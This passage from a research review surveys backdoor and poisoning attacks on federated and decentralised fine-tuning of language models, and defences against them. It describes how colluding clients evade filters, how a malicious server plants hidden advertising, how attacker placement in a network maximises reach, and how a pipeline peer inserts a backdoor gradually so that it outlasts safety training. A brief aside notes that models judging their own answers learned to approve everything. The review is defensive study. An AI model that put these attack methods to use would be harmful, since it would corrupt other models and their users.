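| 4 | 92.5–100% | 44–92% | 0% |

FedGraph is worst at recognising a lone attacker, because no other attacker is sending similar updates. A lone attacker was also fairly harmless in these tests. The exception in the third row is a backdoor triggered by a statement that the current year is 2024. With three attackers, FedGraph flagged only 17% of their updates, and the backdoor worked slightly more often than with no defence. The paper does not explain why this trigger worked with three attackers but failed with two and with four.

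FedGraph does not consistently keep the success rate below 10%, despite the claim that it does. On Llama, two triggers for unwanted refusals still worked 15% and 18% of the time, and one that made the model answer harmful requests worked 21% of the time. In a film-review classification test, the rates were 29% to 50%, but they were about as high without the trigger, so they mostly reflect ordinary mistakes.

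A bigger concern is that the models' perplexity scores are abnormally high. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a working model of this size usually scores in the tens or lower. The score was 353 after training with FedGraph and over 255,000 with plain FedAvg. Either the training severely damaged the models or the measurement went wrong, and both possibilities make it harder to predict how the defence would perform in a system that people use.

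When honest clients' data became very uneven, FedGraph still flagged 85% of malicious updates on average, although it missed almost half of those with the 2024 trigger. It also remained effective against attackers who poisoned only a fifth of their data. When attackers doubled the size of their updates, the shared model broke down and produced repetitive output, which would reveal the attack.

These tests leave out attackers who deliberately avoid resembling one another. In one of the recorded rounds, the honest updates had no links. In such a round, colluders who kept their similarity below 0.8 would have no links either, so all ten clients would have the same three numbers and FedGraph could not tell them apart. The sum-preserving attacks described above show that colluders can vary their updates without changing the joint effect. I therefore expect FedGraph to work better against attackers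 who train on the same poison without considering the defence than against a group that knows how it works.

The extra comparisons are practical for small groups. With 50 clients, they made each round about 20% longer. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of clients, from 1,225 for 50 clients to almost 500,000 for 1,000.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

All these filters need individual updates, which can reveal something about a client's private data. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that hides them from the server. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask $r_{ij}$, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Client $i$ sends

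$$y_i = u_i + \sum_{j > i} r_{ij} - \sum_{j < i} r_{ji}, \qquad \text{so that} \quad \sum_i y_i = \sum_i u_i$$

If two clients have the values 1.0 and 1.2 and share the mask 57, one adds the mask and sends 58.0, and the other subtracts it and sends −55.8. The server can't work out either client's value from one of these numbers alone, but it can add them to get 2.2, the correct total. Real protocols also handle clients that drop out partway through.

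Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the total of the client updates, so it cannot rank values for a median, measure distances for Krum, compare angles for FLAME, FLTrust or FedGraph, or build up histories for FoolsGold. Operators therefore have to choose between keeping individual updates private from the server and using these defenses to protect the model. Secure aggregation hinders graph-representation poisoning, which depends on reading honest updates, but it helps most other attackers because a client can send a hugely enlarged update that nobody can trace.

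Grouping clients is a partial solution. The server securely adds up the updates within small groups and then applies a filter such as the median to the group totals. This hides each client's update among a few others, but each attacker now contaminates a whole group's total. If the server randomly divides ten clients, four of them malicious, into five pairs, there is about a 95% chance that at least three pairs will contain an attacker. Most of the totals are then contaminated, and the median no longer protects the model.

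Clients can also attach a cryptographic proof that the length of their hidden update is within an agreed limit. This makes clipping possible again, but it adds computation and doesn't restrict the update's direction or prevent collusion. Specialised hardware could filter the individual updates without showing them to the server's operator, if the clients trust the hardware.

The server can still examine the combined model. Lian and colleagues judge that defences that act on the combined update or on the model's behaviour are less vulnerable to colluders who disguise their individual updates. However, these defences either lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs or depend on trusted resources such as clean data.

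## Defences that check the data, the behaviour or the finished model

Filters fail when malicious updates look ordinary, or when every honest client's update is slightly poisoned. Other defences examine the training examples, search for planted behaviour or repair the model after training. These defences depend less on how attackers divide their updates, but each addresses only some of the attackers' goals.

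### Cleaning the data at the clients

Clients can read their own examples, so they can look for poison that the server never sees. In their ten-client experiment, Zhao and colleagues also had each client run a detector designed for data held in one place, but it found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples. Each client had too few examples for the detector to compare, and when most of a client's examples are poisoned, the detector can mistake the poison for normal data.

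ProtegoFed, the method they propose, lets honest clients combine what they find without showing one another any text. It runs once, before training:

1. For each example, the client computes the gradient, which describes how the adapter would have to change to reduce the error on that example. It uses a single $B$ matrix in the model's last layer, with 16,384 entries.
2. The client applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient as a sum of slow and fast waves.
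3. It groups examples with similar transformed gradients and sends the average of the largest group to the server.
4. The server groups the clients' averages in the same way and sends back the average of the largest group.
5. Each client adds this global average to its own examples as an extra point, groups them again and keeps only the group that contains that point.

The method relies on the fact that a backdoor teaches the model to give the same output for many different inputs. Neural networks learn such simple patterns quickly, and the patterns appear mainly in the low-frequency components, so poisoned examples resemble one another more than they resemble clean ones.

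In the main tests, 25 honest clients tuned Vicuna-7B, and 10% of each client's examples were poisoned. The attackers were again an unspecified number of data suppliers, who shared a trigger and a target output. Across four datasets and four kinds of trigger, ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate was zero. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean usually left the backdoor working, because poisoned examples affected every client's update. ProtegoFed also removed the backdoor from eight other models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

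The exchange with the server matters most when some clients hold mostly poisoned data. In the most uneven test, clients found only about half of the poisoned examples on their own, but nearly all with the global average. ProtegoFed also worked when 60% of the clients held mostly poisoned data, but those clients formed two equal groups with different triggers and outputs, so the clean clients were still the largest group. If the attackers had all used one trigger, the largest group of averages would probably have been poisoned.

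Colluding clients can also lie about their averages. In another test, up to 40% of the clients sent averages of poisoned examples and trained on poisoned data. The honest clients still found over 99% of the poison in their own data, but the colluders' updates reached the shared model. With 40% of the clients colluding, the backdoor worked 40% of the time under ProtegoFed alone, but it never worked when the server also filtered updates with FreqFed.

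ProtegoFed takes about 13 seconds, or 1% of the training time. With no poison in the data, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, its reported scores imply that almost half of the examples it discarded on the smallest model were clean. It also reduces privacy, because the server must see one average gradient from each client individually. Zhao and colleagues point out that this average does not correspond to any real example, but they did not measure how much it reveals.

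All of these attacks made the model add the same misleading text to its answers. The researchers tried to evade ProtegoFed by giving one trigger four different outputs. ProtegoFed then found only 62% of the poisoned examples, but the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time even without a defence. An attack that weakens safety training also has no single output, but it works well. Its poisoned examples might not stand out from clean ones, and the researchers did not test this.

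### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion starts from the finished model and looks for a small change that produces the same output on many different inputs. For an image classifier $f$, a method such as Neural Cleanse solves this problem for each possible label $y$:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $p$ is a pattern, $m$ is a mask that determines which pixels the pattern replaces, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\ell$ measures how far the classifier's answer is from $y$. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises large masks. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, that label probably has a backdoor. The defender can then train the model to ignore the patch.

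*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why finding a backdoor's trigger is harder in text than in images. First, words are discrete, whereas pixels can change gradually, which lets a defender follow the gradient towards a better patch. Second, there are about $30{,}000^k$ possible triggers of $k$ tokens. For three tokens that is 27 trillion, which would take about 312 days to test at a million per second. Third, some words produce the target output without any backdoor. For example, "terrible" makes any working classifier rate a film review as negative.

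The method therefore starts from a short list of single tokens and adds others one at a time. It rules out words that are legitimately associated with the target class by comparing the model's internal activity on a candidate with its activity on clean examples of that class. It reports a backdoor if a candidate causes the model to make many mistakes with unusually high confidence.

A defender can try each of a classifier's few labels, but a chatbot can produce any text, so the defender must also guess what the attacker wants it to say. The trigger might not be a phrase either, since one of those used in the ProtegoFed tests was a biblical writing style.

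Searches for short triggers have improved. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares two search methods, CSO and an alternative, on Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with up to 12 billion parameters. Both always found a one-token trigger. For two-token triggers, CSO scored 14 to 19 out of 20 and the alternative scored zero. For three-token triggers, CSO scored 24 to 30 out of 30 and the alternative scored 7 to 19. The maximum score grows with the length of the trigger, so the scores may count recovered tokens rather than complete triggers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports similar scores for CSO on text classifiers. None of these tests involved federated training or triggers divided among attackers.

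Checking a suspected trigger is easier than discovering one. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) tests a search for backdoors that make a model overlook passages of text. The true trigger ranked first of 192 candidates on every suspect model, but the paper recommends the method only for checking triggers the defender already suspects.

Trigger inversion needs some clean examples but no client updates, so it works with secure aggregation. The search can take a lot of computation, and the repair can reduce accuracy, as it did on split triggers in image models. Lian and colleagues also list a variant, FLIP, in which clients search for triggers locally and train the model to resist them.

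### Pruning and smoothing

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without searching for its trigger. The defender runs clean examples through the model, removes the units that hardly respond and retrains the rest on clean data. This works if the backdoor uses units that ordinary inputs leave idle, but fails if it shares units with normal behaviour, which can't be removed without damaging the model.

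Fine-pruning takes fairly little computation and needs no data from clients if the server has its own clean examples. It is unreliable on text as well as on images. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* describes ProAttack, a backdoor attack on text classifiers that uses a particular prompt wording as its trigger and leaves all training labels correct. Researchers at Nanyang Technological University tried four defences against it, including fine-pruning. None stopped the attack on every dataset, and some reduced accuracy on clean text.

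Randomised smoothing can provide a mathematical guarantee. The defender makes many copies of the model, adds different random noise to the parameters of each and takes a majority vote on the answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning answer gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$. Changing the original parameters by $\delta$ cannot change the winner as long as

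$$\lVert \delta \rVert < \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If poison moved the parameters by less than this bound, the model gives the same answer as it would have given without the poison. CRFL, a version for federated training, also clips the model and adds noise in each round to limit how far poison can move it. The bound applies to the total change, so attackers gain nothing by dividing a change among several clients. They can still exceed the bound if together they make a larger change.

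The guarantee is weak for large models. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and a vote of 99% to 1%, the largest change it can guard against is about 0.023. For an adapter with 16,777,216 parameters, the noise has a typical length of 41, about 1,760 times that bound. More noise would raise the bound but also damage the answers. Each vote requires running many copies of the model. Long free-text answers are rarely identical, so it is unclear how to count them. The clipping and noise can be applied to the combined model, so the server doesn't need to see individual updates for that step.

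### Repairing safety after training

Ye and colleagues proposed that the server repair a model after malicious clients have weakened its safety training. The server needs examples of harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary requests with helpful answers. It can take these examples from an existing dataset, or have another language model or the damaged model write them. When a model writes the safe answers, its instructions include a reminder that the request is dangerous. The server then trains the finished adapter on 1,000 examples for 500 steps.

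The table shows the share of safe answers before and after repair in their experiments on Llama2-7B with three malicious clients out of ten.

| Honest clients' data | Attackers' data | Before repair | Existing dataset | Another model's examples | The damaged model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | Beavertails | 26.0% | 44.2% | 84.2% | 72.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat | Written by a model | 11.4% | 34.3% | 83.1% | 72.7% |
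| WildChat | Beavertails | 12.3% | 17.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% |
| WildChat | Written by a model | 5.8% | 13.3% | 72.5% | 62.1% |

Repairing the models with generated examples made them safer than they had been without an attack, while six robust aggregation rules improved the share of safe answers by at most 5.4 points. The repair also raised the unattacked WildChat model's share of safe answers from 43.3% to 74.6%. A simpler test based on matching phrases gave worse results for repairs that used the damaged model's own examples. With WildChat and Beavertails, the repaired model scored 51.5% on this test, compared with 79.0% without an attack.

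The repair needs no client data and works with secure aggregation. It takes 500 steps, a sixth of the 3,000 that the clients took during training. On a ten-point scale, helpfulness on ordinary questions fell by at most 0.27 when the repair used examples from another model, and by at most 0.41 when it used examples from the damaged model itself.

This method is designed to counter a general loss of safety. It does not address leaks of private data, and it could miss planted refusals. Al Mamun and colleagues found that a model that refuses questions about a chosen topic can still score well on safety. A safety test would therefore not reveal the problem, and training the model on more examples of refusals would not fix it.

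Backdoors are also hard to repair this way, because the server's examples don't contain the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) studies a setting where each party trains some of a model's layers. A backdoor in a one-billion-parameter Llama model made it answer up to 94% of harmful requests, and the backdoor still worked on more than 60% after further safety training.

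Nobody appears to have repeated Ye and colleagues' exact repair on newer models. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeats the attack on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but its main comparison leaves out the repair. On Llama, with LMSYS-Chat and Beavertails, two malicious clients out of ten reduced safe answers from 75.8% to 20.8%, and three reduced them to 14.8%. With three attackers, seven robust aggregation rules produced safe-answer rates between 11% and 21%. A small classifier for detecting malicious adapters raised the rate to 77.1%. This result contradicts the earlier view that malicious and honest updates are too similar to separate, although the classifier must first learn from labelled malicious updates and could miss an unfamiliar attack.

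Similar repairs outside federated training have had mixed results. *TRACE* (2026) describes a method that needs only brief training on a small set of safety examples. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compares repairs on Llama3.1 and Gemma2 after different kinds of harmful fine-tuning. Most repairs worked about equally well on models damaged through LoRA and some of its variants, but a repair sometimes made the answers less safe on models damaged through direct preference optimisation.

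### Adapter rank as a limit on backdoors

The Nanyang researchers proposed LoRA adapters with a low rank $r$ as a defence against ProAttack. Such an adapter can store only a limited correction, so it might learn the task without learning a backdoor. According to Help Net Security, low-rank adapters substantially reduced the attack success rate and largely preserved accuracy, but the success rate rose again at higher ranks. The study's first author, Zhao Shuai, cautioned that the right rank depends on the task, which limits LoRA as a general defence.

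*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained with 25 poisoned examples worked 52.8% of the time at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Rank 8 was still enough for the ordinary task. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) offers an explanation from image generation: low-rank corrections favour smooth, general changes, whereas a backdoor must make the model respond very differently to nearly identical prompts, such as "a car" and "a cool car".

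Federated experiments are less reassuring. The clients in the ProtegoFed tests used rank 4, and without a defence the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in 13 of 16 tests, although those clients had far more than 25 poisoned examples between them. In principle, even rank 1 can be enough, because a rank-1 correction can detect one feature of the input and push the model towards one output. A low rank probably makes a backdoor harder to learn from a few examples, but it does not rule one out.

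Low rank can also make it harder to remove a backdoor already in the base model. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) finds that tuning poisoned models with LoRA or its variants can leave the backdoor working almost every time. Adding a training constraint, RoRA, sharply reduced the backdoor's success rate across a wide range of ranks, so rank was not the deciding factor.

Choosing a low rank saves computation and reveals no extra data, but it could reduce accuracy on harder tasks. Averaging the clients' adapter matrices keeps the rank at $r$, whereas stacking them, as FLoRA does, lets ten clients with rank 8 produce a joint correction of rank 80. Stacking avoids the errors that averaging introduces, but it would probably weaken any protection that a low rank provides.

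### When the server is malicious

The defences described so far assume an honest server. A malicious one could skip the checks, return a false average in ProtegoFed or plant a backdoor after the last round. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a server that secretly adds advertising to a question-answering model. The server cannot see the clients' text, but it uses their updates to recover some of the words they trained on. Another language model turns these words into plausible examples, and the server trains the finished model on a mixture of clean and poisoned versions of those examples.

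In the main tests, the server was the attacker and all four clients were honest. On LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the advertisement appeared in 75% to 100% of answers to questions with the trigger, while the quality of ordinary answers changed little. On LLaMA, the attack had a success rate of at least 90% even when it used only 5% of the clients' updates. Lowering the adapter rank from 1,024 to 512 reduced the success rate on LLaMA from 93% to between 72% and 75%, but on Qwen the rate was still 92% to 95% at rank 512. Both ranks are far higher than those in the studies of rank as a defence.

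Zhu and colleagues then tested four responses. Adding noise to the clients' updates left the attack's success rate at 95% or more. It also roughly halved the quality score of ordinary answers, even though the noise was too weak to give a practical privacy guarantee. With secure aggregation, the attack still worked 98% to 100% of the time, because the combined updates revealed enough about the data.

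Clients could notice the attack by comparing the sizes of the changes, since the final one was 2.4 to 2.9 times as large as usual. This takes little computation and no extra data, but a careful attacker could make a smaller change. Further training on the client's own clean data was more effective. The attack's success rate fell from 95% to 80% after 20 steps, 42% after 40 and 8% after 100, with five questions and answers per step. This training keeps the data private, but every client must do the extra work and ends up with a slightly different model. The researchers did not test a backdoor designed to survive the training.

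Of the other defences, trigger inversion and fine-pruning could still work against a malicious server if clients ran them on the model they received. There are no results for either against this attack, and the trigger would be hard to identify because differently worded requests also worked 84% to 92% of the time. The server's safety repair offers no protection if the server is the attacker, and smoothing's guarantee no longer holds if the server changes the model after the protected training. Clients using ProtegoFed could still clean their data locally, but they could not trust the global average, and the server could still alter the finished model.

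Clients can also demand proof that the server combined their updates correctly. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) lets auditors check that the server applied an agreed robust aggregation rule, but the server must see every update. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, 2025) combines verification with secure aggregation for networks with millions of parameters. In *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026), a client plants a short-lived signal in its update and looks for it in the combined model. On an image model, this check was over 1,000 times faster than cryptographic methods.

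Such a check can stop the advertising attack only if it covers the model that clients finally receive, because in that attack the server acts after the last honest aggregation. When updates stay hidden, the check confirms only that the server combined them correctly, so the verified total still includes any poisoned updates from malicious clients.

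## Attacks and defences when there is no central server

Training without a central server removes the danger of a malicious server, but no single party sees every update, so each participant, or peer, has to decide what to accept from the others.

The attacks available to a malicious peer depend on what the peers exchange. In the setup closest to ordinary federated training, each peer tunes its own LoRA adapter and swaps it with a few neighbours, so an attacker can send a poisoned adapter. In shared reinforcement learning, peers exchange written answers, so an attacker can write answers that train the other peers' models into unwanted behaviour. In pipeline training, each peer holds one slice of the model's layers and passes its results to the next peer, so an attacker can change its own slice or falsify the numbers it sends.

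### Exchanging adapters with neighbours

In each round, a peer trains its adapter on its own data, sends it to its neighbours and averages the adapters it receives with its own. Over several rounds, it also learns from distant peers through the peers in between. Backdoors spread the same way, because an honest peer that averages in a poisoned adapter passes on part of the backdoor.

Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured how a backdoor spread among 16 peers, each with three neighbours. The peers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat or Qwen3-8B for 24 rounds. One attacker poisoned 15% or 30% of its own data, depending on the dataset, so that the model would refuse any request containing a trigger word. By the end, the backdoor worked 48% to 63% of the time on the attacker's neighbours, which had never trained on a poisoned example.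 In the run that the researchers plotted round by round, the neighbours looked clean for about ten rounds before the backdoor's success rate climbed.

A peer with three neighbours receives too few adapters to estimate what a normal one looks like, which rules out most of the filters that a server can use. When adapted to this setting, one such filter, AlignIns, rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and still missed between 3% and 25% of the malicious ones.

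The paper's own defence, CHORUS, evaluates an adapter by its behaviour. Before averaging, each peer loads its neighbour's adapter into the shared base model and runs two tests.

For the first test, the peer picks a random dictionary word and builds 30 prompts. Each prompt shows a few example requests with answers, including a refusal of a request that contains the word, and ends with a new harmless request that also contains it. A backdoored model copies the refusal far more readily than a clean one, even though the word is not the attacker's trigger. The peer shares its result with the other receivers of the same adapter, and they reject the adapter if more than half of them saw refusals on over 25% of their prompts. Averaged over receivers, the attacker's adapter refused 43% to 93% of the prompts, depending on the round, while honest adapters refused at most about 10%.

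The second test looks for a refusal sentence that the adapter has memorised. The peer collects phrases that keep recurring in the adapter's answers when none of the examples contains a refusal, and pools them with the phrases that the other receivers found. For each phrase $y$, it then measures how much more likely the phrase becomes once the prompt includes it as an example:

$$\Delta(\theta, y) = \text{average of } \big[\ell_\theta(y \mid \text{shown}) - \ell_\theta(y \mid \text{not shown})\big]$$

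Here $\theta$ is the adapter and $\ell_\theta$ is the log-probability per token. The example changes the phrase's log-probability a lot under a clean adapter but hardly at all under one trained to produce the phrase, because the phrase was already likely under that adapter. The peer divides its neighbour's $\Delta$ by its own and rejects the neighbour's adapter if the ratio is below 0.1. In one run, the attacker's refusal sentence had a $\Delta$ of about 1.07 on the receivers' adapters and −0.08 on the attacker's, for a ratio of −0.07.

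With CHORUS, the attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours was at most 2.2%, which is about how often a clean model refuses such requests. The peers rejected every malicious adapter in every round and at most 4.7% of the honest ones. On Llama with one dataset, the first test alone missed about 10% of malicious adapters and the second about 8%, but no adapter got past both. The first test weakens in later rounds as the backdoor becomes established, while the second needs a few rounds to collect phrases. Running both tests made training take three to four times as long.

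The threshold of 0.1 may need to change for other models or backdoors. The researchers set it within the gap they had observed between malicious adapters, whose ratios never exceeded 0.024, and honest ones, whose ratios never fell below 0.110. The attacker also always used one fixed refusal sentence, which the second test is good at finding. A backdoor that varies the wording of its refusals, or does something other than refuse, could be harder to catch. This matters because an attacker that trained its adapter to pass the first test succeeded by round 15, and only the second test caught it.

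The main results involve one attacker. The peers also rejected every malicious adapter in single runs with two and three attackers. But Biswas and colleagues placed the attackers so that no honest peer had more than one malicious neighbour and no attacker received another attacker's adapter. The attackers therefore could not vote for one another.

CHORUS assumes that most of each peer's neighbours are honest. If each peer has three neighbours, two colluders next to a third colluder could declare its adapter clean and outvote its only honest neighbour. The second test resists this better because each receiver reaches its own verdict. However, it covers only four of the pooled phrases, mostly those that receivers report finding most often. Colluders might be able to keep the real refusal sentence out of those four by reporting other phrases with inflated counts, but the experiments did not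 include this attack.

### Where the attackers sit

A central server passes whatever it accepts to everyone, so it makes no difference which clients are malicious. Among peers, an attacker at the edge of the network may reach few others before training ends. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, measure this reach without running any training. Let $W$ be the table of averaging weights, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight that peer $i$ gives to peer $j$'s model. The entries of $W^t$ then give the weight that flows from one peer to another in $t$ rounds, along all possible routes. The influence of a set of attackers $\mathcal{B}$ on the honest peers $\mathcal{H}$ over $T$ rounds is

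$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}}\ \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}} (W^t)_{ij}$$

Suppose six peers form a ring, and each gives a weight of one third to itself and to each of its two neighbours. If two attackers are neighbours, each sends a third of its weight to an honest peer in the first round, and $\Phi_1$ is 1/6. If they are not, each sends two thirds to honest peers, and $\Phi_1$ doubles to 1/3.

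The same reasoning holds for larger networks. In the averaging scheme that Gabrielli and Tolomei use, the weights that all peers give to any one model add up to one. If there are $m$ attackers, the formula therefore becomes

$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\Big(Tm - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{i, j \in \mathcal{B}} (W^t)_{ij}\Big)$$

The attackers do best when as little of their influence as possible flows back to them. This favours positions with many connections, where a node keeps less weight for itself, and positions far from other attackers. Whether connections or distance matter more depends on the network.

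In the experiments, 50 peers, five of them malicious, trained a small classifier of handwritten digits for 30 rounds. The attackers shared a trigger and a target label, and each poisoned a fifth of its own data. The table shows how often the backdoor worked on honest peers in four of the six kinds of network.

| Network | Random positions | Most connected peers | Peers spaced far apart | Positions chosen by $\Phi_T$ |
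|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tight groups joined in a ring | 38.6% | 37.0% | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| A few hubs with many connections | 19.7% | 49.6% | 34.3% | 59.5% |
| A dense core and a sparse periphery | 17.0% | 50.4% | 31.9% | 60.6% |
| Links between nearby peers only | 32.3% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

The number of attackers and the share of data they poisoned were the same in every column, so the differences come only from the attackers' positions. Coordinating the choice of positions therefore makes the attack more effective, unlike splitting a trigger in its usual layout. The benefit is largest in networks with hubs or a core, and small where all positions are much alike.

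The attackers' positions in the network can also make a defence look better than it is. BALANCE is a robust aggregation rule in which each peer accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the peer's own. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated its original test set-up with 20 peers, four of them malicious. With the attackers in their original positions, a backdoor worked 39.2% of the time on a random network and 16.0% on a ring. When they moved the attackers to positions chosen by $\Phi_T$ and changed nothing else, the rates rose to 99.8% and 82.4%.

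These attackers knew the whole network and could compromise any peer. That is realistic for someone who can study a published network and break into a few machines, but less so for someone who joins wherever there is a free place. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison with language-model adapters. The best positions would also be less obvious if CHORUS were in use. Attackers who spread out would reach more honest peers, but mostly honest neighbours would judge their adapters. Attackers who cluster together could win votes but would waste much of their influence on one another.

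### Exchanging answers for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a reward for each and learns to produce more answers like the well-rewarded ones. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a common version for language models. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a simple rule gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if not. Each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

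$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes every token of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

Peers can share this work with little communication, because they need to exchange only text. In the horizontal arrangement, all peers contribute a few answers to every question. In the vertical arrangement, each peer picks its own questions and writes all the answers for each one. Either way, every peer then trains its own model on all the answers.

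Rewarding an entire answer with a single number creates a weakness. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) had a malicious peer submit answers with correct results but unwanted material in the reasoning. The reward depended only on the result, so the honest models learned the unwanted material along with the solution.

Suppose a group has 12 answers, and a malicious peer wrote three of them. If its three are correct and the nine honest ones are wrong, $\mu$ is 0.25, $\sigma$ is 0.43, and each poisoned answer has an advantage of 1.73. In general, if a share $c$ of the answers is poisoned and only those are correct, their combined pull on the model is

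$$c\,\hat{A} = c\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{c}} = \sqrt{c(1-c)}$$

The pull is greatest when half the answers are poisoned, but poisoning a fifth of them is enough to reach 80% of the maximum. It weakens as the honest models improve. If three of the nine honest answers are also correct, the advantage of a poisoned answer drops to 1. The attack therefore works best early in training, on tasks that the models cannot yet do.

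In the main experiments, one of four peers was malicious, and the models were 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The attacks had success rates of up to 100% in as few as 50 iterations, depending on their goal. In the first attack, almost all answers from honest models came to include a planted phrase. In the second, about 90% of the relevant answers contained a false sum, and in the third, just over half of the programs loaded a code library that an attacker could control. The fourth more than doubled the length of the answers, which makes a model more expensive to run. The attacks also worked on 3-billion-parameter models, mostly after a delay.

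Blagoev and colleagues propose two defences. The first is for peers that all hold the same model. Each peer runs an incoming answer through its own model and checks that every token was among the 50 most likely at that point. This check stopped the planted phrase and the code library, but not the false sum, because a wrong digit is often among the 50 most likely tokens. It could not stop the long answers either, because the attacker had generated them with the shared model. Peers could catch some of what the check misses by publishing their random seeds and making their calculations exactly repeatable, so that others could regenerate each answer. The researchers did not build this.

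The second defence also works when peers have different models. A separate model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, judges every answer, and the peer sets the reward to zero if the judge finds anything wrong or irrelevant. The judge stopped the planted phrase and the code library. The false sum spread until about iteration 50, after which the honest models unlearned it. The long answers got through again because they were correct and relevant. A limit on length would contain them, but the right limit depends on the task.

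The judge also rejected about 25% of a set of good, honest solutions. Its reliability depended heavily on whether the researchers asked it to reason before deciding. It accepted 3.75% of the answers with the planted phrase when they did, and 86% when they did not. A larger judge was not always better, since a 32-billion-parameter version accepted 37% of these answers. When the models judged answers themselves, they learned to approve everything. The tests did not include an attacker who wrote answers to deceive the judge.

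Blagoev and colleagues allow for several collaborating attackers, but say that only the malicious share of the answers matters, so two attackers among eight peers have the same effect as one among four. This is true if they all submit the same kind of poison. In the horizontal arrangement, colluders can pool their answers to make up enough of every group for the attack to work, since it failed when the malicious share was very low. In the vertical arrangement, a lone attacker already controls whole groups, and reducing the malicious share hardly weakened the attack.

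Neither defence relies on a vote, so colluders cannot outvote honest peers as they might in CHORUS and can only send more answers. In the main experiments, each iteration used 384 answers, and the attacker wrote 96 of them. At an acceptance rate of 3.75%, the judge would let through three or four of the attacker's answers, and twice as many if half of the peers were malicious. The first few did no lasting harm in the tests, but nobody has measured how many it would take to cause any.

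### Holding one slice of the layers

Pipeline training is for models too large for any single peer to hold. It divides the layers into consecutive stages, each held by a different peer. A stage receives activations (intermediate results) from the previous stage and sends its own to the next. Gradients then pass back through the stages, and each peer uses them to update its layers. A peer holding a middle stage never sees the training text or the model's answers, so it cannot carry out ordinary data poisoning.

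A backdoor is still possible. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* describes one that outlasted safety training. The experiment split a one-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages and gave the second to a single attacker. The attacker first privately trained a backdoored copy of the public base model, changing only the layers in its own stage. While the peers tuned the real model on financial conversations, the attacker added this change to its stage in small portions.

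With the trigger, the backdoored model answered 94% of harmful requests, compared with about 20% for the model trained without an attack. The attack hardly changed the model's error on financial text, so monitoring the training would not have revealed it. Adding the backdoor gradually also made it more durable, since the same safety training suppressed a backdoor added all at once. The suppressed backdoor may still have left traces, like the inactive backdoors that Sanderson and colleagues studied. The attacker has to know the base model and which layers it will hold, but peers in such a project would usually know both.

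The experiment included no defence and only one peer per stage. In larger projects, several peers hold copies of the same stage and average their changes, which would dilute one attacker's backdoor and allow robust aggregation. Colluders who held most copies of a stage could overcome both.

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, address a cruder threat, in which peers send false activations or gradients to ruin the training. Their scheme places trusted verifiers between the stages. A verifier keeps a moving average of what the peers at one stage send:

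$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar{h}_t$$

where $\bar{h}_t$ is the average of the current activations and $\beta$ determines how slowly the moving average changes. The verifier compares each peer's activations with $m_{t-1}$ in four ways, such as by distance and by the share of entries with the opposite sign, and does the same for gradients. It flags a peer whose deviation is far outside the usual range. Five such violations lead to a ban, while a peer that behaves well for long enough has earlier violations removed. When a verifier flags a peer, it also warns the verifiers further along, so that they don't blame honest peers for errors they have merely passed on.

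In the main tests, 128 peers trained a 600-million-parameter Llama model, with eight peers at each of 16 stages. A quarter of the peers at each stage were malicious, but only a quarter of those were active at a time. The detection score is F1, which combines precision (the share of banned peers that were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious peers that the verifiers caught). The loss measures the model's error at the end of training, and was 3.82 without an attack.

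| Sabotage | Detection score | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| False activations, 12 kinds | 88–100% | 3.89–11.76 | 3.81–3.84 |
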